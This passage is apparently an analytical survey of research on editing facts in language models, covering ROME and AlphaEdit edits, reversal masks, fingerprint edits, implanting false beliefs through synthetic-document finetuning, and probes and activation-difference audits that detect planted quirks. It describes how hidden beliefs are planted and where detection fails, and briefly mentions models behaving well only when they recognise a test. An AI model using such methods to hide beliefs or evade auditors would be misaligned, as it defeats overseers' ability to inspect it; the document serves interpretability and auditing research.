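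ROME changes only one matrix, which leaves open whether the other layers store enough to produce "Seattle" and whether attention is what stops them.

### One mask for 3,000 edits

In the main experiment, the researchers looked for a fixed set of weights that every edit depends on. They used ROME to plant 3,000 CounterFact facts, each in its own copy of the model, and trained a single mask $K$ on all 3,000 edited matrices. The mask has a 0 or 1 for each weight, so multiplying it entry by entry with an edited matrix $\hat{W}$, written $\hat{W} \odot K$, sets some weights to zero and keeps the rest. During training the entries can be fractions so that gradient descent can adjust them, and a threshold then turns each into 0 or 1.

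The loss has three parts:

- a penalty for any difference between the masked model's predictions and the original model's
- a penalty if the mask removes more than 10% of the weights
- a penalty unless the original answer is about 20 times as probable as the planted one

For MEMIT, the researchers planted 1,000 facts in one batch and trained a mask for only the last edited layer. They tested the masks on new edits, 1,700 for ROME and 1,000 for MEMIT. Without a mask, the edited models preferred the original answer for at most 7.2% of the facts.

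| Method and model | Weights removed | Prefers the original answer | Same top prediction as the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama-3.2-3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama-3.2-3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

The training and test facts came from the same ten relations, so a mask could have learned something about those relations, such as which languages are most often the right answer. The researchers checked this with 1,000 ROME edits from ten other relations. The mask for GPT-2 XL still made the original answer win 77% of the time. For Llama-3.2, the rate fell from 79% to 59%, so part of what its mask learned was probably specific to the training relations.

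### Does the mask undo the edit or favor the original answer?

Training rewards the mask for making the original answer win, whether or not it does so by removing the edit. The GPT-2 XL result gives some reason to suspect that the mask does more than remove the edit. In Meng and colleagues' tests, the unedited model favored the true answer on only about 78% of CounterFact records, but the masked model favored it on 82% of the test facts. The unedited model may simply do better on these ten relations than on the rest, but the mask may also promote true answers that the original model did not favor.

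Comparing top predictions avoids this problem. But unedited GPT-2 XL gave the true answer an average probability of only 4.5%, so the prediction that the mask restores must often be a word other than the true answer.

The mask also removes original weights, because an edited weight is the sum of the original weight and ROME's change to it, and setting it to zero deletes both. In GPT-2 XL, the update had a norm of 18.47 over the whole matrix but only 1.85 over the positions that the mask removed. If these are ordinary Euclidean norms, the update's norm over a random tenth of the matrix would be about 5.8. So the mask mostly misses the positions ROME changed most, and much of its effect may come from deleting original weights.

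Results with simpler pruning rules support the same conclusion. In GPT-2 XL, the researchers had to remove about 40% of the edited matrix's weights, starting with the largest, to reverse most edits. Resetting the same weights to their pre-edit values worked far less well than setting them to zero, so deleting original weights helps restore the old answer.

Removing nearly the whole matrix, column by column, also restored the original answer for 90% of the edits. This is good evidence that the rest of the model holds enough information to favor that answer, and it fits Hase and colleagues' suggestion that many layers could store a fact. But a mask could therefore succeed just by weakening the edited layer.

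The learned mask is at least more precise than that. It removes far fewer weights, and in most cases the model predicts ordinary text about as well as before, as measured by perplexity (lower is better). In GPT-2 XL, ROME edits raised perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5 on average, and the mask brought it down to 25.7. The exception is MEMIT on Llama-3.2, where perplexity rose from 9.5 to 10.8 after editing and to 12.5 with the mask.

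Four controls would help to separate the explanations:

- **Reset the masked weights to their original values.** This removes only ROME's changes at those positions. If the old answer no longer returns, the mask had been working by deleting original weights.
- **Apply the mask to the unedited model.** If true answers become more probable there too, the mask favors them regardless of any edit.
- **Use random masks** that remove the same number of weights from each row. These would show how much reversal comes from general damage.
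- **Plant answers that the model already gives.** A mask that removes ROME's signal should make such an answer less probable again, while a mask that favors original answers should not.

Even if the mask passed all four, the structure that edits share could come from ROME's formula. The formula uses the same matrix and the same $C^{-1}$ for every fact, regardless of how the model stores those facts.

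### Can an edit avoid the masked weights?

The researchers also kept the mask active while ROME made new edits. Edit success fell from 98% to 38%, and they concluded that edits need the masked weights.

The 38% figure may largely repeat the earlier result, in which applying the masks after editing left the planted answer ahead for 18–32% of unseen ROME edits. It is somewhat higher, possibly because ROME partly compensated for the mask when computing the edit with it in place.

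ROME's formula also assumes that it can change every weight. In the earlier two-by-two example, ROME changed the identity matrix so that the key $(1,1)$ returns $(3,1)$. Suppose a mask sets the top right weight to zero:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.4 & 1.6\\0 & 1\end{pmatrix} \odot \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\1 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.4 & 0\\0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The key now returns $(1.4, 1)$, close to its original value of $(1,1)$, so the mask has nearly reversed the edit. But an editor who knew about the mask could set the top left weight to 3, so that the key would return $(3,1)$ without using the masked weight. This would do more damage elsewhere, since the stored key $(2,0)$ would return $(6,0)$ instead of $(2,0)$.

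The same approach works for a full-sized matrix. Let $\tilde{k}$ be the key with zeros wherever the mask removes a weight from row $a$, and let $r_a$ be the change that row's output needs. Adding

$$\Delta w_a = \frac{r_a\,\tilde{k}^T}{\tilde{k}^T\tilde{k}}$$

to the row gives exactly the required output, provided that $\tilde{k}$ is not all zeros. In GPT-2 XL, even the most heavily masked row keeps about a quarter of its weights. So an edit doesn't strictly need the masked weights, although ROME's standard formula may need them, and an edit that avoids them may do more damage.

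### What later attention layers do

An attention head writes a weighted sum of information from earlier tokens. At the end of the prompt, its output is

$$\sum_j \alpha_j\,W_OW_V\,h_j$$

where $h_j$ is the (normalized) state at token $j$, the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head copies from it, and $\alpha_j$ is the attention that the head pays to that token. A head can therefore contribute more to "Paris" either because it pays more attention to the Space Needle or because the state there now contains more of "Paris". Only the first is over-attention in the literal sense.

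*One Mask to Rule Them All* measures the edited layer's whole contribution to an answer's logit (its score before the model converts scores to probabilities). In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer added 4.55 to the planted answer's logit, while the same layer in the original model added 0.13 to the true answer's logit. Later attention layers also contributed much more after the edit, but the contribution of later MLPs changed little. The mask removed most of the increase from attention.

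That last result would be expected if attention carries the planted answer to the end of the prompt, because anything that reverses the edit at the subject should then reduce what attention carries. The evidence from Llama-3.2 is also hard to interpret, because the planted answers had an average probability of 0.02% in the edited model. An edit that determines the model's answer should make that probability far higher, so the measurement may have used the wrong token.

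*Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) measured attention to explain why edits spread to other questions when the edited subject appears in the prompt. After a ROME edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, GPT-J may complete "The color of Eiffel Tower is" with "New York". On questions like this about the edited subject, GPT-J preferred the true answer 79.7% of the time before editing and 11.9% after. When the prompt stated the planted fact and then asked about a different subject, the figure fell from 62.0% to 30.4%.

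Editing increased attention to the subject's last token, and the increase correlated with the probability of the planted answer (about 0.5 on both tasks). To test for a causal link, Wang and colleagues ran the edited model with the original model's attention weights in ten consecutive layers. The probability of wrongly giving the planted answer fell by 54% on one task and 90% on the other, so excess attention seems to explain much of the spillover.

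Extra attention to the subject matters less for the edit itself than for its side effects on other questions about the subject. Researchers added a term to ROME's search for $v^*$ that penalizes changes in heads that attend unusually strongly to the subject. On GPT-J, edit success went from 99.88% to 99.76% and paraphrase success from 99.6% to 96.4%, while success on other questions about the subject rose from 11.9% to 27.8%. If edits worked mainly by attracting extra attention, the penalty should have made many more of them fail. Some extra attention may still help, because the penalty doesn't eliminate it and an edit counts as successful even if the planted answer only narrowly beats the original. A stricter test would fix all attention weights at their original values on the edit prompt and measure the planted answer's probability.

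### Prompts that bring back the old answer

If the old fact survives an edit, the right prompt might retrieve it. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) calls an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to an ordinary prompt but returns to the old one when the prompt starts with a suitable prefix. The paper uses three kinds of prefix. For an edit that changes the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, the prefix might be a question such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?", a Wikipedia summary about Biden, or his name repeated.

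In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the Wikipedia summary brought back the old answer for 55% of ROME edits and 73% of AlphaEdit edits, while the question brought it back for 38% and 35%, respectively. These rates overstate how often edits fail in general, because Xie and colleagues built the test set from cases where a ROME, MEMIT or MEND edit had already reverted.

The prefixes also contain the old answer, so the model may be copying it from the prompt. Xie and colleagues found later attention heads whose outputs pointed to the old answer, and switched them off. With ROME edits, this lowered the old answer's average probability from 57% to 36% and raised the new answer's from 16% to 21%. These heads clearly affect the answer, but switching off heads that copy words from the prompt would have the same effect. Testing a prefix that mentions a third person could help show whether the model is copying.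 If the edited model gives that person's name as often as it gave the old answer, the answer is coming from the prefix and tells us little about what the model still stores.

### Reversing some edits and keeping others

A shared mask reverses edits indiscriminately, whereas the method of Jiang and colleagues reverses selected edits by shrinking entries of the matrix's largest components. They hypothesize that each edit occupies only a few of those entries, and that edits therefore stay separable if there are not too many. The table adds other models and MEMIT to the earlier comparison with editing facts back. The target is again 50 of 100 CounterFact edits. The first number is the share of targeted facts that returned to their original prediction, and the second is the share of other edits whose predictions stayed the same.

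| Edits | Shrinking entries | Editing back |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, Mistral-7B | 84% / 90% | 81% / 94% |
| ROME, Llama-3-8B | 76% / 84% | 76% / 91% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 82% / 84% | 79% / 90% |
| MEMIT, Mistral-7B | 62% / 70% | 65% / 84% |
| MEMIT, Llama-3-8B | 59% / 55% | 59% / 77% |

Editing back preserved more of the other edits in every row, so the results don't support the idea that edits occupy separate places within the components. Reversing a single fact was easier. When Jiang and colleagues reversed ROME edits one at a time in GPT-2 XL, shrinking entries restored the original prediction for 95% of them, compared with 87% for editing back.

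The method's selectivity depends heavily on a loss term that penalizes changes to the matrix's output at any token other than the subject's last. Without this term, the share of other ROME edits preserved in GPT-2 XL fell from 74% to 23%, about the same as when the largest components are removed. The term probably helps by confining the change to inputs that resemble the targeted subjects' keys. ROME's formula already assigns each edit to a key, so edits to different subjects should be separable in this way wherever their entries lie.

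The reversal was also weaker on the exact prompts used for the edits. Jiang and colleagues trained it on paraphrases, where it brought the predictions of ROME-edited Mistral very close to the original model's (a divergence of 0.10). On the original edit prompts, the divergence fell from 7.21 to 1.42, a large improvement that still left some of the edit's effect in place.

### Do edits survive later training?

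Finetuning can undo an edit by accident. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) compared 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and finetuning. They trained edited models on commonsense or multi-step questions unrelated to the edits. Some runs updated every weight, and others used LoRA or its variant DoRA. LoRA freezes the existing weights and trains a small low-rank addition to them. The table shows edit success for 1,000 zsRE edits, before and after training on commonsense questions.

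| Edits | Before | After LoRA | After full finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 99.1% | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-J | 99.3% | 84.7% | 99.0% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 77.9% | 43.5% | 81.2% |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 93.1% | 54.5% | 24.7% |
| MEMIT, Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 46.5% | 10.2% |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 2 7B | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |

Full finetuning hardly affected the edits in GPT-J but removed most of them in Llama 2, so it doesn't consistently preserve or remove edits. The size of the losses is also uncertain. For 10,000 AlphaEdit edits to GPT-J, LoRA lowered edit success by 39.8 percentage points, but the paper counts only 25.3% of the successful edits as having failed afterwards. These figures can't both be right if they use the same definition of success. Determining whether edits are unusually fragile would also require the same measurements for facts the models learned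 in pretraining.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit's edits are more fragile because they lie in input directions that ordinary text hardly uses, so finetuning can overwrite them without raising its own loss. But if the training keys hardly use a direction, plain gradient descent hardly changes what an output matrix does there. This is because the matrix's gradient is a sum of terms $g_tk_t^T$, one for each training token, where $k_t$ is the token's key and $g_t$ is a vector of errors. LoRA starts from random directions and common optimizers rescale each weight's update, so either could still change what the matrix does in those directions. Changes in other layers could also undo the edit.

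In one experiment, finetuning unedited layers was enough to make many edits fail. Llama 2 began with 100% success on 1,000 AlphaEdit edits from CounterFact. Finetuning only the edited layers lowered this to 57.8%, and finetuning only the unedited layers lowered it to 60.3%, even though the update matrix was still fully intact in the latter case. A tool that looks for changed weights could therefore correctly find an edit even though the model no longer gives the planted answer.

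The paper also reports that finetuning all layers left 90.6% of these edits working, which would mean that training fewer layers removed more of them. This comparison is doubtful because the figures for all layers match those the paper gives elsewhere for GPT-2 XL, and its other results for Llama 2 in the same setting are between 49% and 57%.

When finetuning removes an edit, the old answer doesn't always return. In one example, the original model named Paris as the place where the engraver Laurent Cars worked, the edit changed this to Philadelphia, and the finetuned model answered London. In another, the answer went from India to Poland and back to India. If edits only suppress old facts, removing an edit should restore the old answer. But finetuning also changes the layers that would produce it, so a few examples can't show whether the edit or the finetuning erased an answer that doesn't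 return.

### Edits designed to last

Some developers want their edits to survive so they can later show that someone else's model is a copy of theirs. They plant a fingerprint, which is a secret prompt with an unlikely answer. In *FPEdit*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a version of AlphaEdit to plant ten such pairs, with prompts like "MODEL OWNER" and answers like "MICROSOFT". They then finetuned four models on three instruction datasets. On average, the models still gave the planted answer 98.3% of the time after full finetuning and 99.6% after LoRA.

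Fingerprints made by planting the same pairs with ordinary finetuning worked only 72.8% of the time to begin with, and 78.0% and 74.3% of the time after later finetuning. Because they started low and didn't weaken on average, these results don't show that edits last longer than trained associations.

It is less clear why these edits survived when so many in Cheng and colleagues' study did not, since both studies used AlphaEdit on GPT-J and Llama 2. Possible reasons are that there were only ten fingerprint edits per model, that each had to work for only one exact prompt, and that the finetuning data differed. The fingerprints may also have lasted because they had no well-established old answer to compete with, which would fit the idea that ordinary edits have to keep suppressing one. Planting both invented facts and replacements for known facts in the same model, then finetuning it, would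 test this last explanation.

Mixing in another model's weights did more damage. When Wang, Liu and colleagues merged a fingerprinted Llama 2 with the unmarked chat version, the fingerprints worked 99% of the time at a ratio of 8 to 2 but only 58% at 7 to 3. If merging averages the weights, the edit seems to work almost fully with 80% of the update but much less reliably with 70%.

Li, Yi and colleagues (*From Construction to Injection*, 2025) add redundancy by planting several acceptable answers to each secret prompt. Their loss also requires each planted token to outscore its strongest competitor by a set margin. They report that, on average, at least 75% of fingerprints remained detectable after changes such as finetuning, pruning and merging. Accepting any of several answers makes this test easier to pass, so the figure isn't directly comparable with those for single-answer fingerprints.

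## Planted edits compared with facts implanted by training

A fingerprint edit has to work for only one exact prompt, while a fact learned in ordinary training affects many answers, including those to questions that never mention it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how closely implanted facts resemble facts learned in ordinary training. They put false claims into Llama 3.3 70B by prompting, by editing with AlphaEdit, and by synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on many generated documents that treat a claim as true.

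### Three ways to implant a story

The experiment used 24 claims, grouped by how plausible a model would find them beforehand.

| Grade | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | 5 | An uprising against Syria's Assad government failed in December 2024 |
| Events shortly before it ends | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehoods | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
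| Egregious falsehoods | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

Each claim came with a story, several paragraphs long, about a world in which it is true. In the cake-baking story, which counts as egregious, professional bakers heat the oven to 450°F instead of 350°F, use frozen butter, and add vinegar and boiling water to the batter.

- **Prompting:** Claude wrote 20 system prompts (instructions that come before the conversation) to make the story as convincing as possible. The researchers kept the one that worked best.
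- **AlphaEdit:** The researchers split the story into single-sentence claims, and Claude rewrote each as a subject with an old object and a new one, such as 350°F and 450°F.
- **Synthetic document finetuning:** A language model wrote 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers added 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained the model on the mixture with LoRA. Generating the documents cost about $80 per story.

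### Do other answers change?

The first group of tests covered consequences of the false story. For cake baking, the tasks included writing code for a smart oven, answering a question about heat safety in commercial kitchens, and roughly estimating bakeries' equipment maintenance budgets, which depend on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. A second language model judged whether each response fit the false story or the truth, and the researchers dropped ambiguous responses.

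Prompting and finetuning both did well on these tests, though less well for egregious claims. AlphaEdit did poorly, often implanting one detail or consequence of the story without the rest.

Much of finetuning's success came from the variety of the documents. When Slocum and colleagues trained on 40,000 paraphrases of the story instead, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on indirect ones. The usual measure of edit success would miss this difference because it is based on direct questions about the planted answer.

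Low rank doesn't seem to be what makes an edit shallow. LoRA with rank-one updates implanted the claims well after ten passes through the documents, but not after one. Each update has the same rank as a ROME edit, but LoRA usually changes many matrices, so this training isn't equivalent to a single ROME edit.

### Do the claims survive a challenge?

In one robustness test, the prompt told the model that someone had just finetuned it on something false and that it should answer from first principles. In others, the model had to find the errors in a text that repeated the false story, or defend its answer against Claude for four turns.

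The finetuned models kept most of their claims, often defending them with details from the story, while the prompted models often gave theirs up. The test may partly explain this difference, since the prompted models were told first to believe the story and then to doubt it. Conflicting instructions can't explain why AlphaEdit also did poorly, because its edits are in the weights.

Egregious claims were more fragile even after finetuning. The model trained on the gravity story used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text. With six other claims, letting a finetuned Qwen3-32B reason for up to about 1,200 tokens made almost no difference. It reversed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases, although it was instructed to look for contradictions.

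### Two kinds of truth probe

A model could repeat a claim while still representing it internally as false. To check for this, Slocum and colleagues used truth probes, which are linear classifiers that read a model's activations and label statements true or false. For an activation vector $h$, a logistic regression probe computes

$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^Th + b)}}$$

where training sets the direction $w$ and the offset $b$.

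The researchers trained the standard probe on 200 true and false statements about unrelated topics, such as whether a named entity is a company or an artist. The probe's input was the last token's activations at layer 35 of the edited 70B model. They then tested it on the implanted claim and the original fact, and counted the implant as successful only if the probe got both wrong, labeling 450°F true and 350°F false.

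By this measure, both prompting and synthetic document finetuning succeeded for most claims, but not the most egregious ones. The paper draws no separate conclusion about AlphaEdit from this probe. Prompted claims passed even though the model abandoned many under pressure, so passing the standard probe is weak evidence that the model holds a claim deeply.

The standard probe also tests only one direction, and an implanted claim could look true along that direction but differ from real knowledge along another. The adversarial probe searches for such a difference. The researchers used the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the same model, then added 20 non-implanted topics. They trained a probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until they had tested every topic.

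Without the true implants, the probe could succeed by recognizing anything the model had learned from synthetic documents. With them included, the adversarial probes identified most implanted falsehoods as false, whichever method had implanted them. The exceptions were finetuned claims about recent events, including all five about events after the training data ended and three of the five about events shortly before. No linear probe of this kind could distinguish these falsehoods from genuine knowledge.

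These are also the easiest falsehoods to implant, because a model with no information about December 2024 has learned no conflicting account of what happened in Syria. A ROME edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris, by contrast, conflicts with a location the model has already learned.

Detection by the adversarial probe also does not prove that the model disbelieves a claim. Slocum and colleagues examined one probe and found that it relied partly on features associated with hypothetical scenarios and with how normal something sounds. Their synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" much more often than ordinary web text, so the probe may have responded to this style. When they left the true implants out of training, the probe detected more of the claims about events before the cutoff but still missed some.

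### Was this a fair test of AlphaEdit?

AlphaEdit was designed to change subject-relation-object triples, and a multi-paragraph story doesn't divide neatly into them. Slocum and colleagues describe this difficulty using their story about a Kansas abortion amendment. "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" is short enough to edit but doesn't identify the amendment. Adding the state, year and topic identifies it but also changes the activations at the subject's last token, which AlphaEdit uses as the key. The edit then applies to the whole phrase instead of the amendment.

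A story may also give several new values to nearly the same key. Suppose two rewrites about cake baking have the same key $k$ but different target values $v_1$ and $v_2$. The matrix can return only one value for $k$, and the squared error

$$\|\hat{W}k - v_1\|^2 + \|\hat{W}k - v_2\|^2$$

is smallest when $\hat{W}k = (v_1 + v_2)/2$. Halfway between a value that produces "450°F" and one that produces "frozen butter", the model may give neither answer reliably. Finetuning doesn't have this problem, because it can adjust many matrices until all the claims fit together.

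Slocum and colleagues tried several formats for the rewrites and used the best. Giving AlphaEdit more rewrites of each claim didn't consistently help. According to their appendix, they updated the MLP's up-projection, the matrix that expands its input, at a single layer, whereas Fang and colleagues edit the output matrices of several layers. This may be a mistake in the description, but if the experiment did edit a different matrix, the result is weaker evidence about AlphaEdit as others use it.

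The experiment shows that AlphaEdit is a poor way to implant a detailed story, but it doesn't establish whether a successful edit of one simple fact is also shallow. To test that, researchers could plant the same triple by editing and by finetuning, keep only the cases in which both models give the new answer equally often, and compare their answers to indirect questions and their probe results.

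### Edits that work in one direction

Even for a single triple, ROME leaves much of the model's related knowledge unchanged. Its update acts mainly on keys similar to the edited subject's key. A prompt that never names the subject usually has no token with such a key, so the edit has little effect on the model's response.

Informal experiments on GPT-2 models fit this prediction. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a model places the tower in Rome if the prompt names the tower. If the prompt mentions Rome but not the tower, the model writes about the Colosseum. It can still mention the Eiffel Tower when given a prompt about Paris. After an edit that changes the actress Danielle Darrieux's native language to English, the model still answers French if the prompt identifies her by one of her films.

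Edits also spread unevenly to related words. An edit to a model's answer about what cheese is made from sometimes changed its answers about cheddar and other cheeses, but had no effect on its answers about "fromage", the French word for cheese. By contrast, the claims that Slocum and colleagues implanted with English documents carried over to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. The models may explain part of this difference, since Llama 3.3 70B is far better at other languages than GPT-2.

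An edit that works in only one direction may still resemble a learned fact, because Meng and colleagues regard the model's own associations as one-directional too. Synthetic documents can state a claim in both orders, which a single ROME edit can't do. Researchers would need to finetune on documents that state the claim in only one order to find out whether the direction problem is specific to edits.

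### What narrow finetuning leaves behind

Facts implanted by finetuning may be deeper, but they aren't hidden. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that other researchers or they themselves had finetuned for a narrow purpose, 20 of them on synthetic documents. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 samples of unrelated text and averaged the difference between their activations at a middle layer:

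$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h_{j,n}^{\text{finetuned}} - h_{j,n}^{\text{original}}\right)$$

Here $j$ is one of the first five token positions and $n$ is the text sample. The average difference relates to the training topic even though the text does not. When the researchers translated this difference into tokens for the cake-baking model, they got words such as "Culinary". When they added a multiple of it back to the activations, the model produced text about baking methods in response to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

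They then gave these results to a GPT-5 agent that could also send five prompts to both models. It identified the broad purpose of the finetuning for 91% of the models. A second agent, which could only question the models, identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts. Both agents had more trouble with details, where the first scored at least 4 out of 5 for 30% of the models and the second for 1%.

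Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a constant push toward baking lowers the loss on all of them. To test this, they replaced the finetuned model's activation along $\bar{\delta}$ with the original model's:

$$h' = \frac{\bar{\delta}\bar{\delta}^T}{\|\bar{\delta}\|^2}\,h^{\text{original}} + \left(I - \frac{\bar{\delta}\bar{\delta}^T}{\|\bar{\delta}\|^2}\right)h^{\text{finetuned}}$$

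This resembles direction ablation, but it restores the original level instead of setting it to zero. The replacement made all three tested models worse at predicting the finetuning documents and two of them better at predicting ordinary text. The third, Gemma 3 1B, got slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, but only by about as much as when the researchers replaced its activations along comparison directions.

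Finetuning can also affect unrelated knowledge. *what happens when you train models on false facts* compares scores for simple true statements, such as that the Great Wall of China is in China, with scores for simple false ones. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the true statements scored 0.90 and the false ones 0.02 before finetuning. The scores were 0.83 and 0.04 after training on the cake-baking story, and 0.70 and 0.03 after training on a story in which arithmetic varies from place to place.

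### Would the same test find an edit?

A ROME edit should leave a different signal in the activations. On unrelated text, it usually changes the edited matrix's output only a little, but the change always lies along the residual $v^* - Wk$, the vector that pushes the model toward the planted answer.

An auditor with both models could therefore scale up the difference at the edited layer and perhaps read "Paris" from it, even on text that never mentions the Space Needle. Averaging the differences may not work, since the edit can add a multiple of the residual for some keys and subtract one for others. Later layers would also distort the signal, and rounding could hide it if it is very small. This prediction comes from the formula, and nobody seems to have tested it on ROME edits.

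After narrow finetuning, the average difference shows a topic that the model has become inclined to bring up everywhere, whereas after an edit it would show the vector that the matrix adds when it receives the subject's key. An auditor with both models could also locate an edit by subtracting the weights. Subtraction reveals finetuning too, but those changes may be spread over many layers, and there is no formula for tracing them back to a subject.

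### Finetuned models also differ from one another

The traces that finetuning leaves depend heavily on how the model is trained. Minder and colleagues found that adding even one unrelated document for every ten training documents made the trace much weaker, although in one Llama model it also weakened belief in the false facts. Slocum and colleagues put a short tag at the start of each synthetic document and excluded the tag from the loss. The tag and the web pages together made the models less likely to mention the implanted topic elsewhere, but asking a finetuned model whether it held any surprising beliefs still often revealed the implanted claim.

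In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) systematically varied the training method across 61 small models. Each model was trained to have one of three quirks: believing the cake-baking story, favoring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in discussions of the military. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, which removes one obvious reason a tool might find the quirk more easily in some models than in others.

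Success rates still differed widely depending on how the quirk was trained in. One of the tools, an activation oracle, is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. It led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models, but only 16.3% of the time in new models trained on those models' responses (distillation). The rate was 10.8% when the researchers had worked the quirk into the data a developer used for its own preference training, which teaches a model to prefer some responses over others.

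Adding unrelated data had a less consistent effect than Minder and colleagues' results suggest. In eight comparisons using the activation oracle, it made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two, and little different in four. Szablewski and colleagues used much smaller models than some in the earlier study, and the two studies measured success differently, so their results may conflict less than they appear to. Either way, a tool's score on one finetuned model can't be taken as its score on trained behaviors in general.

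### How representative are planted edits?

The main arguments for using edits as test material are that the researcher knows exactly what changed and that edits take little time and compute. An edit takes seconds, while implanting one of Slocum and colleagues' stories requires training on 20 million tokens of synthetic documents. Researchers can therefore make thousands of edits at randomly chosen layers, which gives a much better estimate of a tool's error rate than a few dozen finetuned models can.

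The objection to planted edits is that a tool may succeed by finding something that flaws learned in training may not have, such as the oversized component that some ROME edits leave in a weight matrix. But edits aren't always easy to find. Without the original weights, EditScope could name hardly any of the objects planted with AlphaEdit.

Shallow edits also complicate grading. Suppose an edited model answers 450°F but a truth probe labels that answer false. The probe may have failed, or it may have correctly detected that the model still represents 350°F as true. The update matrix can't show which happened, because it records only what the researcher changed.

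*Would this change your answer?* shows how far results on planted behaviors can fall short of results on natural ones. Its researchers looked for odd behavior in responses to real users' prompts and found causes by changing the prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 of 30.

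The researchers then asked an AI agent to predict whether such changes would alter a model's behavior. Three tools that read activations, including activation oracles, didn't improve its predictions, although the same kinds of tools had helped uncover finetuned quirks. The researchers explain that a finetuned quirk often shows up as a concept missing from the prompt, such as a secret word. The cause of natural behavior is usually in the prompt already, so the tool has to connect it to the response. One tool's plain-language descriptions of activations included such a connection for only 0.6% of the changes that did alter the behavior.

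A ROME edit resembles the finetuned quirks in this respect, since "Paris" appears inside the edited model when the prompt mentions only the Space Needle. But "Seattle" appears inside the unedited model in the same way, because recalling any fact brings in something the prompt doesn't contain. Edits may therefore be reasonable stand-ins for learned facts, even if they are poor stand-ins for behavior like Gemma's coding mistake.

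The same paper defends artificial tests in general. Interpretability tools are most useful when there is no other way to check their answers, for example when a developer wants to know whether a model behaved well only because it recognized a test. Nobody can grade a tool on such cases, so the paper recommends grading it on a proxy task that has known answers and asks questions of the same form. Failure on the proxy is a bad sign for the real cases, while success is useful evidence only to the extent that the proxy overlaps with them.

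By this argument, it is better to ask which components of an edited model produce an answer than which matrix someone changed, because the second question has no counterpart in an unedited model. However, the update matrix supplies only part of the correct answer to the first question. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models made in several different ways, with the behavior equally strong in each. These could include models made by computed edits, finetuning and distillation that all give the same planted answer.
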